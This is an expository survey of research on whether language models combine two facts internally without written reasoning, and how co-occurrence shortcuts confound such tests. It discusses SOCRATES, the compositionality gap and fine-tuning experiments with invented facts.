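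There is a standard way to correct for the fact that some entities appear everywhere. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ].

Kang and Choi use a version of it as one of their baselines. The following example uses invented numbers for a collection of 10 million paragraphs. One question starts from a large technology company, and its answer is "United States". The other starts from a little-known singer, and its answer is a small town.

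| | Company and "United States" | Singer and small town |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs with the head entity | 100,000 | 200 |
| Paragraphs with the answer | 2,000,000 | 500 |
| Paragraphs with both | 25,000 | 8 |
| Expected by chance | 20,000 | 0.01 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 1.25 | 800 |
| PMI | 0.3 | 9.6 |

The company and the United States appear together over 3,000 times as often as the singer and the town. Ju and colleagues' cut-off of ten would put the company in the group with evident shortcuts and the singer in the other group. But a fifth of all paragraphs mention the United States, and that share rises only to a quarter among paragraphs that name the company. The singer's name is a far stronger clue to the town. If a model answers "United States" for the company, it may be making the same guess it would make about any company, which is a relation–answer shortcut.

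PMI, however, exaggerates the association between rare pairs. Two names that each appear once, in the same paragraph, would get a ratio of 10 million, although a model is unlikely to learn much from one paragraph. Nobody has established which measure best tracks what a model learns, so it would be sensible to report both the count and the PMI. PMI also doesn't solve the Coca-Cola problem. That would require comparing questions whose single-hop facts the model knows equally well, or counting only the paragraphs that leave out the bridge entity.

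### Wrong answers and the company they keep

Wrong answers are better than right ones for studying the effect of co-occurrence, since fame and well-known facts should push a model towards the right answer. If a model's wrong answer is something that often appears with the subject, association is a plausible explanation.

Kang and Choi tested GPT-J and three smaller models on single facts, using statements such as "The capital of Canada is", and counted how often each subject and each candidate answer appeared in the same document of the Pile. In 38% of GPT-J's failures, its answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. For example, it gave London as Tim Mitchell's birthplace (246 shared documents) instead of Detroit (19), and Google as the owner of Bell Labs (5,167) instead of Nokia (1,744).

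This is suggestive, but again there is no comparison with chance. London appears in far more documents than Detroit, so it would often have the higher count even if GPT-J's answer had not depended on Tim Mitchell and was just a common birthplace. Kang and Choi also report that the proportion rises steeply as the right answer appears less often with the subject, from 15% when it ranks second among the words that appear with the subject to 85% when it ranks around sixty-fourth. Some of that rise is automatic, because a lower-ranked right answer has more words above it for the model to choose.

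Larger models also showed the effect. In 2023, Kang and Choi found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on facts whose subject and answer often appeared together, though the researchers had to use counts from the Pile, which was not those models' actual training text. Gottesman and colleagues found the same relationship in newer open models, but only small ones. Outsiders cannot count co-occurrences for today's leading commercial models because their training text is undisclosed.

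Nobody appears to have published the equivalent count for two-hop questions. It would involve finding cases where a model knows both single-hop facts but gets the two-hop question wrong, such as answering "Canada" to the question about Avril Lavigne, and checking whether the wrong answers co-occur unusually often with the head entities. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes more generally that a model hallucinates when a frequent association outweighs the line of inference that the prompt calls for, even if the model has the facts it needs. Lavigne's case would be an example, but estimating how common such cases are would require counts from real training text.

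Other researchers infer the association from a model's behaviour instead of counting it. In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reworded two-hop prompts and masked parts of them to see whether the model still gave the right answer. With Meta's Llama 2 7B, they put 1,878 of 4,728 questions in a "factual shortcut" set and 328 in a "latent reasoning" set. Over 2,500 fell in neither. They present co-occurrence in training text as the source of the shortcuts, but the masking test only shows that the model did not need the whole question. That can happen for several reasons, including a good guess, so we can't treat the 1,878 as a count of links that co-occurrence created.

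### Changing the training text

The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model on text that differs only in how often the head and answer entities appear together, and compare how they answer two-hop questions. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done exactly this. The closest experiments change something else in the training text, and each provides partial evidence.

In their experiment with invented countries, Zhang and colleagues varied co-occurrence within each single fact. Their indirect text used the passages about coloured cities and two other templates, both multiple-choice questions whose options included three randomly chosen wrong cities.

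After training on the plain statements, the models failed to tell "is" from "is not". Their negation ratio, which is the probability of the right city after "is" divided by its probability after "is not", was close to 1. A second ratio, which compares the right city with a random other city, was high. After training on the indirect text, both ratios were high.

The advantage of the indirect text on two-hop questions held across three models:

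| Model | Facts | Plain statements | Indirect text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Invented | 38.8% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Invented | 35.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Invented | 36.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Real, recently changed | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | Real, recently changed | 77.9% | 85.7% |

The gap is much smaller for the real facts, which came from updates to Wikipedia. That is partly because the 8B model could already answer 27.4% of those questions before any extra training, and the 70B model could answer 49.7%.

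Zhang and colleagues also found a difference in where the models stored what they learned by undoing, layer by layer, the changes that training had made to the weights. In models trained on the plain statements, the ability to answer simple questions depended mostly on the middle layers, while tasks that needed more than recall depended on the lowest third. They then reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their original weights and trained on the plain statements again. This raised two-hop accuracy on the invented facts from 38.8% to 51.2% in the 8B model, which suggests that the easy association had interfered with learning the facts properly.

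The experiment shows that fine-tuning can produce the kind of learning that a bare association between a head entity and a final answer would need. It doesn't show such an association, because the training text paired Andoria with Copperton and Copperton with its lion, but no template paired Andoria with the lion. The comparison is also slightly confounded, because two of the three indirect templates were questions with answers, so the models got practice in the test format as well as a different kind of text.

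Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, divided the people in their pretraining text into those who appeared in passages that combine facts and those who never did. Models that recalled 97% of the single facts still failed at questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. Adding passages that combine facts, in nine different formats, helped with new questions about the people in those passages but never with questions about the others.

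Appearing in the right kind of text clearly mattered here, but the pairing of head and answer may not have been the reason. If the models had only stored the answers that appeared beside each name, they should have gained little on new questions, provided those questions also had new answers. The models seem instead to have learned to treat certain people as possible bridges or starting points for a second lookup. Karmim and colleagues suggest that this exposure is necessary for latent multi-hop reasoning. That does not fit well with *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, where large pretrained models could combine an invented fact with a real one, although the invented entity cannot have been in any such passage.

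*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) trained models on varying mixtures of plain statements of fact about people and worked multi-hop examples, leaving some of the facts out of the examples. On questions that need those facts, models trained on a mixture did better than models trained on either kind of text alone, and accuracy fell as more facts were left out. This again suggests that the kind of text a fact appears in matters, but the experiment does not separate that effect from how often two names appear together.

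A direct link might also form without any text that connects the two ends. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) further trained an open model from the OLMo 2 family on single-hop facts only. Among the questions the model then answered correctly, it still linked the head entity to the final answer when the prompt left out the first relation, as in "the novel was born in the city of". A test that looks only for a strong connection between the novel and the city would classify this as a subject–answer shortcut. But the connection could run through the author, whom the model may supply itself, and the training that strengthened it did not include the two-hop facts. The novel and the city may have appeared together in the model's original training text, so co-occurrence remains a possible cause, but finding such a connection is not enough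 to show that co-occurrence created it.

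## Why a correct answer does not show that the facts were combined

Researchers who test whether a model can combine facts without writing anything down usually reason like this:

1. The model completes "Scarlett Johansson was born in the year" with 1984, so it knows the first fact.
2. It completes "In 1984, the Summer Olympics took place in the country of" with "United States", so it knows the second.
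3. It answers the two-hop question correctly.
4. It does not write "1984" before its answer.
5. Therefore it worked out 1984 internally and used it to reach the answer.

The first four statements can be true while the fifth is false. A model that knows both facts could combine them, but if it has also learned to associate Johansson with the United States, the first four statements can hold whether or not it used 1984 to reach its answer. The argument also needs the premise that the model had no other way to reach the answer, which the two single-hop questions can't establish.

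Some of the stated premises can also fail. A model can pass a single-hop question by guessing, as it might with the country of the University of Washington. The fourth statement has become harder to check because some commercial models, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reason in text before they answer, and users can't turn this off. To test Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt (2026), in the LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote the beginning of the model's reply himself and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. He says there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned anyway and the service he used didn't return the reasoning.

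A little arithmetic shows how much the missing premise matters. Take only the questions whose two facts the model knows. Suppose that it composes a share c of them, and that a shortcut gives it the right answer to a share s of the rest. Its accuracy is then

A = c + (1 − c) × s, so c = (A − s) / (1 − s).

When a model answers 40% of the questions correctly, the share on which it combines the facts depends on how often shortcuts give the right answer on questions where it does not combine them. That share is 40% if shortcuts never work, 25% if they work on 20% of those questions, 14% if they work on 30%, and zero if they work on 40%. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases, so test designers have to bring the shortcut success rate close to zero or measure it.

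A wrong answer also doesn't clearly show that the model failed to combine the facts. When a model answers "Canada" to a question about Avril Lavigne, it may have used her birth year, 1984, to raise the probability of the correct answer, "United States", but raised the probability of "Canada" even more because of her nationality. Direct associations between subject and answer can therefore make a model look better at combining facts than it is on some questions and worse on others.

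### Word matching in reading comprehension

The same problem came up earlier in reading comprehension tests, where the model gets the relevant text along with the question. For HotpotQA, a 2018 test set, crowd workers wrote about 113,000 questions, each meant to draw on two Wikipedia articles. The model receives those two articles and eight distractors.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, discuss a question about what the father of Kasper Schmeichel, a Danish goalkeeper, was voted in 1992 by the football statistics body IFFHS. A model is meant to find that his father is Peter Schmeichel and then look up what Peter won. But none of the distractors mentioned anyone else winning an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model could search for those words and find "World's Best Goalkeeper" without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal read 50 randomly chosen questions of this type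 and found such a shortcut in 26.

They then removed the shortcut by adding decoys. To make each one, they copied the article that contained the answer, replaced the answer with a similar word, and replaced the bridge entity with an unrelated name. For example, one question asked where the company that had employed the singer Sachin Warrier had its headquarters, and the answer was Mumbai. The decoy described a company with a different name and headquarters in Delhi. The model switched its answer to Delhi, although Mumbai was still correct. On the whole set, the share of answers that a strong model of the time got exactly right fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. The decoys replaced other distractors, so the model didn't have more articles to read. Some of the remaining 26.7% may still come from word matching, which sometimes picks the right article by luck.

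In this experiment, researchers could hold the question fixed and change only the shortcut, because the shortcut was in the text supplied with the question. When a model answers from memory, any shortcut is in its weights. Researchers can't read it there or put a decoy beside it, so they have to infer it from the training text or the model's behaviour.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues moved the question from reading to memory. Their test set, Compositional Celebrities, asks about things connected to a celebrity's birth, and the model gets no articles to read. They wanted to know how often a model that has both facts fails to put them together, which is the compositionality gap:

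gap = (questions with both single-hop answers right and the two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (questions with both single-hop answers right).

In their earlier paper on latent reasoning, Yang and colleagues report the main finding, that the gap did not decrease as models grew larger.

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on newer models and 18 kinds of task, including factual chains such as book to author to birth year and non-factual ones such as finding a word's antonym and translating it. They gave the model ten solved examples and then a bare input, such as the title of a book. The three-billion-weight Llama 3 failed on 20% to 100% of the questions whose separate steps it could do, depending on the task. On four tasks that they used to compare models, the gap did narrow with size:

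| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, with written reasoning | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with written reasoning | 31% |

The improvements shrank as the models grew, and the 405-billion-weight Llama in its instruction-trained form did no better than the 70-billion-weight version.

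These figures do not show that GPT-4o combined the facts in the other 51% of cases. Larger models also store more composite facts and more associations, and these reduce the gap as effectively as composition does. Some of the questions can clearly be answered from such associations. One asks for the capital of the country where Mount Rainier National Park is located. The answer is Washington, D.C., and the park is in Washington State. Another asks where the maker of the Toyota Alphard, a minivan, has its headquarters. The answer is the city of Toyota, so the model only has to repeat a word from the question.

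### The audit of Compositional Celebrities

Later studies also used Compositional Celebrities to test multi-hop reasoning. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024), for example, based all its experiments on 6,547 prompts from the dataset. These prompts cover 14 types of question, each about an attribute of the celebrity's birthplace, with 117 countries as bridge entities.

In the paper that introduced SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues checked how many of the dataset's questions could allow a subject–answer shortcut. They searched Dolma for documents containing both the celebrity and the answer, and found at least one for 85.3% of the 8,693 questions. The other 14.7% is 1,278 questions, which matches the sum of the rows in their table, but the table gives the total as 1,728, apparently because two digits were swapped.

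The 85.3% is best described as the share of questions for which a correct answer can't rule out a direct link, at least for a model trained on similar text. It does not show that models answered that many questions by shortcut. Requiring a single document is much weaker than the cut-off of ten that Ju and colleagues used, and one mention in a collection of that size may leave no trace in a model. Many of the documents will also contain the bridge entity, as paragraphs about Fanta and Atlanta probably do.

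Some of the remaining 1,278 questions can also be answered without combining the facts, because the search covers only links between the head and the answer. For example, a model asked for the currency of a celebrity's birthplace can guess "euro" without recalling anything about the celebrity, and it will be right for people from many countries.

### Taking the name out of the question

Guesses of that kind are easier to catch by changing the question. The usual filter comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, who built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One of their questions is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They gave each model two shortened versions:

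- "The spouse of the performer is", without the head entity, to find answers that the model gives because they are popular.
- "The spouse of Imagine is", without the first relation, to find answers that the model gives because it associates the song with Ono.

If the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either version, they removed the question for that model. The share of questions removed ranged from 10% for the 12-billion-weight Pythia model to 14% for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.

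The filter works well against relation–answer shortcuts and catches some bare associations. But a stored composite fact passes both checks, because recalling it requires the song and both relations. Biran and colleagues describe this possibility, in which the model treats the two-hop question as a single relation and answers without using the bridge entity.

The second prompt can also cause the filter to remove questions for which the model does use the bridge entity. For example, a model might complete "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" because the song made it recall Lennon and then his wife. With both prompts, only the model's most likely answer counts. If a link between the song and Ono makes her name likely but another name is slightly more likely, the question stays in the test, and the same link can make Ono the top answer when the model sees the full question.

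Karmim and colleagues also object that the filter works on the model's behaviour at test time and doesn't control whether the two single-hop facts appeared together in training. One biography in the training data might say both that Lennon performed "Imagine" and that he was married to Ono, and the model could then answer correctly because it had memorised the two facts together.

### How SOCRATES closes off the shortcuts

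The SOCRATES paper, published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025, uses a procedure with five main steps that combines behavioural checks with a search of training text.

1. Yang and colleagues chose relations that have one stable answer and left out cases like Johansson's, where another well-known fact gives the same answer.
2. They removed questions in which two other models could guess the country from the head entity's name.
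3. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose head and answer entities appeared together in any of them.
4. For each model separately, they ran shortened prompts and removed the questions that the model could answer without the head entity.
5. They excluded cases where the model wrote out the bridge entity before answering, since the answer then no longer depends on latent reasoning.

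The fourth step follows Biran and colleagues in dropping the head entity. For the other shortened prompt, Yang and colleagues drop the whole description of the bridge, as in the prompt that Qwen completed with Einstein, whereas Biran and colleagues drop only the first relation. Yang and colleagues say that the earlier work overlooks subject–object shortcuts, which seems unfair, since "The spouse of Imagine is" is an attempt to catch them. Still, the document search is a stronger check because it covers stored composite facts as well as bare associations. It also partly answers the objection from Karmim and colleagues, because if no document names both the head and the answer, no document can state both single-hop facts by name.

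This name search can miss documents that use initials or only a surname. Its reliability also depends on how closely the 4.8 billion documents match the text that a given model learned from.

After these steps, each model gets a latent composability score, which is the share of questions it answers correctly without writing the bridge entity, among those whose two single-hop facts it knows. On any given set of questions, this score equals one minus the compositionality gap, so only the filtering distinguishes the two measures.

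Suppose, as an invented example, that a model knows both facts for 100 questions. It guesses the answer to 15 of them from a shortened prompt, and in 5 others it writes out the bridge. Filtering out these 20 leaves 80 questions. If the model gets 8 of them right, its latent composability is 10%. If the 15 guessable questions had been kept and the model had answered them all correctly, the score would have been 23 out of 95, or 24%. The model may have combined the facts for some of those 15, as Qwen may have done for the question about Einstein. The 10% covers only the questions that the model can't guess, and how often it combines the facts on the guessable ones remains unknown.

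### What 41 models scored

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The best-known commercial models had low latent composability overall, with 8.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning, so it could nearly always do both lookups if it wrote down the bridge entity in between. That rules out several explanations for its low latent score, such as confusing questions or facts that the model only appeared to have learned.

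The same model did much better in the test by Khandelwal and Pavlick, where it got 51% of the questions right when it could do the separate steps, compared with 7.6% in the other test. The two tests differ in more than shortcuts, since two of the four tasks behind the 51% figure are about arithmetic and antonyms. But the gap suggests that a single figure for "two-hop reasoning" means little without a description of the questions.

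Scores also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of bridge entity. The best models scored over 80% when the bridge was a country, but about 6% when it was a year (the published abstract gives 5%). So they could usually get from a university to its country and on to the national anthem, but rarely from a person to a birth year and on to that year's Nobel laureate.

Yang and colleagues also scored the models on questions that still allowed shortcuts, and the scores were about three times as high. If a model composes the answers to 8% of the questions in both sets and gets 24% right on the set with shortcuts, then by the formula above, shortcuts would supply the right answer to about 17% of the questions it doesn't compose. This assumes that the two sets are equally hard to compose, which may not be true.

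Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can search the text that their models learned from, so the 4.8 billion documents are only a substitute for it. Yang and colleagues therefore also checked for co-occurrences with Google Search, which reaches pages that the open collections lack. This makes it less likely that the filter missed a direct link, but it can't rule one out, because search results leave out much of what a company might have licensed or collected, including books and pages that have since disappeared.

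Researchers can avoid this difficulty with the open model OLMo, because its developers published its training text, Dolma, and versions of the model saved at different points in training. The saved versions show when the model learned each fact. Yang and colleagues followed 110 questions through training, and the model came to answer 13 of them correctly. For 12 of those 13, it gave the correct two-hop answer only after it had learned both single-hop facts.

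Composition requires this order. If the model had learned the two single facts and the two-hop answer in random order, the two-hop answer would have come last for only about four of the 13 questions. But random order isn't a fair comparison, because few texts would state the composite fact, so a model that stored it would probably also learn it late. The order is evidence against the model having memorised the answers early and directly, but it is consistent with both composition and a composite fact learned late. The document filter makes the latter unlikely, since for OLMo it covers the actual training text. Thirteen questions are very few, though. They suggest that one fairly weak model could sometimes compose, but they leave open how often stronger models do.

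### The score depends on the mix of questions

About 96% of the questions in SOCRATES have a year as the bridge entity, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on year bridges and would change a great deal with a different selection of questions.

As a rough model, take 80% as the score for country bridges and 6% for year bridges, and treat every question that isn't about a year as being about a country. If w is the share of country questions, the overall score is

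score = 0.80 × w + 0.06 × (1 − w).

| Share of country bridges | Overall latent composability |
|---|---|
| 4% (roughly SOCRATES) | 9% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 96% | 77% |

The first row's result of about 9% is close to the 8.4% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored, so the rough model is roughly right. About a third of that 9% comes from the 4% of questions about countries. The same language model could score 9% or 77% depending on which questions the designers managed to keep.

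Small differences between models are also hard to interpret. Each percentage point increase in the share of country questions raises the score by about 0.7 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are only 0.8 points apart. The two models were also scored on different questions, because latent composability counts only questions whose facts the model knows, and the shortened prompts remove different questions for each model. If Claude knew the facts for slightly more of the country questions, that alone could explain its lead. The scores for each bridge type are therefore more informative than the total.

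The filter is probably part of the reason there are so few country questions. A document that mentions a Cambodian university is quite likely to mention Phnom Penh, so the search would almost always rule out a question about the capital. A document about a novelist is far less likely to mention whoever won a golf tournament in the year he was born. By removing shortcuts, Yang and colleagues ended up with a test made up almost entirely of the kind of question that is hardest for models. The figure of over 80% for countries is therefore based on a small number of questions.

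### Does the filter pick out obscure people?

A famous person's name appears in so many documents that it will appear beside almost any other well-known name in at least one of them. Johansson and Einstein, for example, almost certainly appear together in some list of celebrities or set of quiz questions. SOCRATES excludes every pair that occurs together even once in 4.8 billion documents, so it tends to lose famous head entities and keep people like Turid Balke and Mario Cuenca Sandoval. If models compose facts less well for obscure names, SOCRATES will understate how well they do it for ordinary ones.

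Latent composability counts only questions for which the model gives both facts correctly when asked for each directly. This excludes obscure names that the model has never learned, but facts it has learned weakly may still lower the score. A model might only just get Balke's birth year right, with 1921 slightly ahead of 1920 and 1922 at the very end of its processing. For a two-hop question, it needs the year earlier and more clearly, so that later layers can use it. Biran and colleagues found that models generally arrived at the bridge entity in later layers when they went on to fail, which fits this explanation.

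Greenblatt provides some direct evidence with a different test. He considered much of the earlier success on real-world facts spurious, and he designed his questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Many of them connect unrelated subjects. One asks who was Miss America in the year you get by adding 1900 to the rapper Tupac Shakur's age at death, a connection that hardly anyone can have written down. When he limited the two-hop questions to facts he thought were better known, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%.

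The rise is large, and direct links are unlikely to have caused it. But the figures appear to be shares of all questions, so some of the rise may be because Opus 4 recalls more of the single facts. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt suggests, with low confidence, that Gemini is unusually good at recalling random facts about award winners. The Opus result is a reason to suspect that SOCRATES underestimates how well models combine facts about famous entities, but it can't be used to estimate by how much.

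The same doubt applies to the threefold difference between questions with and without shortcuts. Questions that allow shortcuts also tend to be about better-known people and places, so models may have done better on them partly because they combined the facts more often. A cleaner comparison would keep the head entity and change only the second relation. For Johansson, that would mean asking about many events of 1984, some whose winners appear beside her in the training text and some whose winners never do.

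### Why countries work better than years

Leftover shortcuts are unlikely to explain a score of over 80% on questions whose bridge is a country. The models couldn't get these answers from the shortened prompts, two other models couldn't guess the countries from the names, and the search found no document with both the head and the answer. For shortcuts to explain the score, the search would have to have missed such documents for most of the questions. The country questions are therefore the best evidence in SOCRATES that models of 2024 could combine facts, though oddly the same models almost never did so when the bridge was a year.

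One possible reason is that encyclopedias and news reports constantly use countries to connect one thing to another, and there are only about 200 countries. In an experiment with invented people, Karmim and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older design, from scratch. It scored at best 76% on two-hop questions about people who had appeared in passages that combine facts, and 1% or 2% on questions about everyone else. If a model can only use a bridge that has connected facts in its training text, every country will qualify.

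But the experiment doesn't quite support that explanation. Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so anyone who had never appeared in a combining passage also had friends who had never appeared in one. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a well-used bridge is enough when the head entity is obscure, as with a little-known Cambodian university. The 76% may also include some stored composite facts, because the passages that helped gave the two-hop fact without naming the bridge. Passages that named the bridge left accuracy at 2% when the models had no others.

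Years may also be harder to use as bridges than countries. "Cambodia" is enough to determine an anthem, but a laureate depends on both the year and the prize. Neighbouring years appear in the same lists and in similar sentences, so a model whose internal state does not clearly separate 1920, 1921 and 1922 could output any of three laureates. This is only a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test with one person and two bridges. Natalie Portman was born in Israel in 1981. If a model can recall both facts, the test could compare its answers on the anthem of her birth country and the winner of the Masters in her birth year (Tom Watson). Her fame would be the same in both questions.

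The other possibility is that models answer country questions with a learned mapping straight from the head entity to the answer, which is neither composition nor a shortcut in the SOCRATES sense. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that for some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the head entity's vector gives a result close to the answer's vector. In the three-billion-weight Llama 3, the better this worked for a task, the weaker the trace of the bridge entity inside the model (r² = 0.65). For example, going from a film to its director's birth year left no detectable trace of the director, while going from a word to the Spanish for its opposite left a clear trace of the opposite. If a similar mapping links universities to things typical of their countries, a model could answer "Nokor Reach" for a university it never saw mentioned with the anthem. Searching for documents that mention both would not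 reveal this, because the model would have learned the mapping from thousands of other pairs.

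## Tests built so that no direct link can exist

The SOCRATES filter can miss co-occurrences that its search doesn't find. Researchers can avoid the need for a search by writing questions that no training text could have answered. They can invent the facts, so that the model sees them only in sentences the experimenters wrote, or combine real facts in ways so unusual that nobody is likely to have written down the answer. A model may handle invented facts differently from those it learned from ordinary text, which makes failures hard to interpret. Unusual combinations of real facts avoid this problem, but a model may still guess some answers, and researchers can build only a few kinds of question this way.

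### Invented couples

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, which first appeared in 2024 and has since changed a good deal, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans invented 693 chains consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. (The names are strange because they had to be single tokens for Llama 3.)

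They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on questions and answers about these people. For 450 of the chains, the training text contained the two single facts, the two-hop question with written reasoning, and the two-hop question with only the answer. The two-hop examples encouraged the models to learn to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, the text contained only the single facts. Each question appeared in 30 wordings, so the training set had 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

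The test used two-hop questions about the 243 held-out chains, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" A subject–answer shortcut can't help with these questions because no text states the composite fact and no fine-tuning document mentions the head entity alongside the answer.

All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the held-out questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues also compared the loss, −log P of the right answer, with the loss after shuffling the answers among the questions. The two stayed nearly identical throughout training. Loss is a more sensitive measure than accuracy because it would reveal even a slight preference for the right city.

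The single-hop test reused questions from the training set, so a perfect score could reflect memorised sentences. This probably matters little, because the models also did well with written reasoning, where they had to use the facts in answers they had never seen.

If models stored facts in random layers, the order of the layers would not fully explain the failure. A model can't use the first fact to look up a second one stored in a lower layer, but about half of the pairs would be in a usable order, so accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues call that a lower bound, because a model may store some facts more than once. They also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts, only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, and then all the layers on the two-hop questions, and ran this cycle twice. The held-out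 loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also weakened the model's recall of the single facts, which may have contributed to the poor two-hop results.

Or perhaps the models never worked out the bridge entity. To encourage this, the researchers added a second training objective, which rewarded Llama 3 8B if its hidden state at layer 10 resembled or predicted the bridge entity at the end of a phrase like "Russ's spouse". The total loss was

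L = L_LM + c × L_aux,

where L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss, L_aux is the new objective and c is a small weight (0.01 or 0.1, depending on the version). The model learned to produce the bridge entity for the training questions but not for the held-out ones, and its two-hop accuracy did not improve. The added objective also had a gap, which Balesni and colleagues acknowledge. It rewarded the model for arriving at Hay, but not for using Hay to look up a city.

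### When both facts share a document

Balesni and colleagues then repeated the first experiment with both facts from each chain in the same training document. They always put the marriage before the birthplace, because a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", which is known as the reversal curse. Llama 3 8B could now answer some of the held-out two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps.

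They count this as successful composition, but they suggest it happens because training on such documents makes the head entity "directly predictive" of the answer, which is a subject–answer shortcut. For example, the model might read "Russ shares a marital bond with Hay. The city which saw the birth of Hay is" and have to predict "Showing". Training raises the probability of "Showing" given all the preceding text, including Russ's name. After many repetitions in different wordings, Russ's name may be enough for the model to predict "Showing", even if it has not learned to look up Hay first.

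The follow-up experiments fit this explanation. In one, the documents included irrelevant details between the two facts, such as Russ's height and his love of bouldering, and accuracy stayed about the same. In another, each document listed several couples and then all the birthplaces. Accuracy fell with three extra couples and reached chance with ten, although the loss was still better than chance. A direct link would weaken like this, because a document with eleven couples puts Russ beside eleven cities. A model that composes should be less affected, since it can still learn who married whom and who was born where. But long lists might make the single facts harder to learn, which would hurt composition too.

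The test questions can't show whether a model goes through Hay or links Russ directly to Showing, because every chain uses the same two relations. A model with only the direct link would still correctly answer the only two-hop question asked about Russ. A better test would be to teach the model, in separate documents, that Hay was born in a different city. If its answer about where Russ's spouse was born changed to the new city, it would have to be going through Hay. If the answer stayed the same, a direct link would be more likely but not certain, since the models in the first experiment couldn't use separately learned facts either.

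This ambiguity disappears when the facts are in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues gave models that had not been fine-tuned one target chain and ten others in random order, then asked the two-hop question. The models got some answers right, and since their weights held no facts about these couples, they must have used the text, where attention can reach both sentences at once. But choosing at random among the eleven cities in the prompt would be right 9% of the time, so only scores well above that are informative.

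Models vary widely in how well they combine facts given in the prompt. In the birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models*, rewording the prompt or changing the answer format did not make the models reliable. By contrast, when Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a lookup table for each hop and repeated the question several times, the model made no mistakes on two and three hops and scored over 75% on four.

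### One invented fact and one real one

The clearest positive result came from chains that start with an invented fact and end with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked it what year her favourite programming language was released, which it could answer only by using what it had already learned about Scala. They made 17 sets of about 20 facts, covering different kinds of bridge entity, and trained separate models on each set.

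On average, the models recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and they answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. If a model must recall both facts to answer a two-hop question, the models could have answered at most about 64% of the questions (0.99 × 0.65), so they combined the facts in roughly three out of ten of those cases. Results varied a lot between types of entity.

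Balesni and colleagues say that shortcuts could not have produced a score above chance. For the relation–answer shortcut, their comparison with shuffled answers supports this. A model that guessed a common release year regardless of the person would do just as well on the shuffled answers as on the real ones, but the models did clearly better on the real ones. The invented names may still allow a shortcut, though. In one of the paper's examples, Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a very common Finnish surname, so a model could guess Finland from the name or go straight from the surname to Helsinki. Nothing in her name suggests Scala, so this affects only some of the 17 sets.

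They also conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them is natural. This is broader than what they tested, because the invented fact always came first and the real fact second. They did not teach models a new fact about a real bridge entity, such as an invented mascot for Scala, and then ask for the mascot by naming Scala's creator instead of Scala.

More broadly, Balesni and colleagues warn against two mistakes. Someone who had seen only the experiment with 243 held-out couples might conclude that language models can't combine facts internally. This would be a spurious failure, caused by an artificial set-up that differs from how these models normally learn. Someone who had seen only scores on real questions might conclude that models combine facts well. This could be a spurious success, since the models may have memorised the answers or the facts may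 have appeared together in their training data. Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 commercial and open models on the real questions from *Hopping Too Late*, using both of its shortened prompts, but they don't treat the scores as evidence of reasoning.

### Memorise first, combine later

Fine-tuned models carry over knowledge from pretraining, which might help or hinder them. To control everything a model has learned, some researchers train small models from scratch on only invented facts.

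Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built the design that later studies have followed. They made up 2,000 entities and 200 relations, then randomly linked each entity to others to give it 20 facts, for a total of 40,000 single facts. Each entity and relation is one token, so a two-hop question has three tokens, one for the head entity and one for each of the two relations. The model has eight layers and uses the GPT-2 architecture.

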